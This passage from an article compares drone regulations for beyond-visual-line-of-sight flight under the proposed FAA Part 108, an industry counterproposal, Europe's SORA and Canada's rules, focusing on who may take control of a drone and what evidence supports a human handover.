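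The FAA would check design more uniformly. Every model, from a small survey drone over farmland to a large one over a town, would need "airworthiness acceptance", for which the manufacturer declares compliance with accepted standards and gives the agency access to its facilities and data. The coalition's low-risk path would drop this requirement entirely, which goes further than Europe, where authorities ask for a minimum of evidence on the interface even at SAIL II.

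### Canada and the comparison

DJI and the coalition both cite Canada as a model because it allows low-risk BVLOS flights without the traffic-management services that the FAA would require in populated areas. Since November 2025, companies there have been able to make these flights in uncontrolled airspace and away from populated areas without applying for each one. The pilot needs a certificate for complex operations, and the company needs an operator certificate.

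The Canadian Aviation Regulations forbid a pilot to fly a drone, autonomous or not, unless he or she can take immediate control of it. A Part 108 delivery drone without a coordinator would break this rule. An inspection drone with control sticks complies as long as the link is up and the operator is paying attention. It is unclear how fast "immediate" is, but the 12 seconds that military pilots took to respond to an alert would be hard to call immediate.

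| Rules | Who may take control | Who must be able to | What proof bears on a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Part 107 with a waiver | the remote pilot, with any controls | the remote pilot | a knowledge test, plus whatever the FAA asks for in the waiver |
| United States, proposed Part 108 | a flight coordinator, by simple commands only | a flight coordinator, unless the manufacturer's accepted instructions call for none | 150 failure-free hours for the model and 5 hours of experience for the coordinator |
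| Coalition's counterproposal | a certificated pilot, with any controls | the pilot | a knowledge test and 10 hours on type |
| Europe, SORA | the remote pilot, as the authorisation describes | the remote pilot, unless the link is lost or the approved operation allows no intervention | tested contingency procedures from SAIL II, a demonstrated interface and a design verified by EASA from SAIL IV |
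| Canada, low-risk BVLOS | a certificated pilot, with any controls | the pilot, immediately | an examination and a flight review for the pilot |

None of the rules in these rows sets a limit on failed handovers or a required number of successful ones. Europe comes closest, because its authorities can ask for a demonstration of a takeover, and a company can offer measured results as evidence. Under Part 108, the FAA would forbid stick control, so it would need no limit for stick takeovers. However, a coordinator who presses "hold" because the drone is heading for a crane is also taking over, and needs as much time to notice the crane as a pilot using sticks would.

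To sell an inspection drone in the United States, a manufacturer would need a button interface and software that can navigate among the wires at a pylon. To sell the same drone in Europe, it could keep the control sticks and focus on readiness checks, command limits and trials with induced errors. The American version might also pass in Europe, where no rule requires sticks. The European version could fly in the United States only if the final rule allows manual control.
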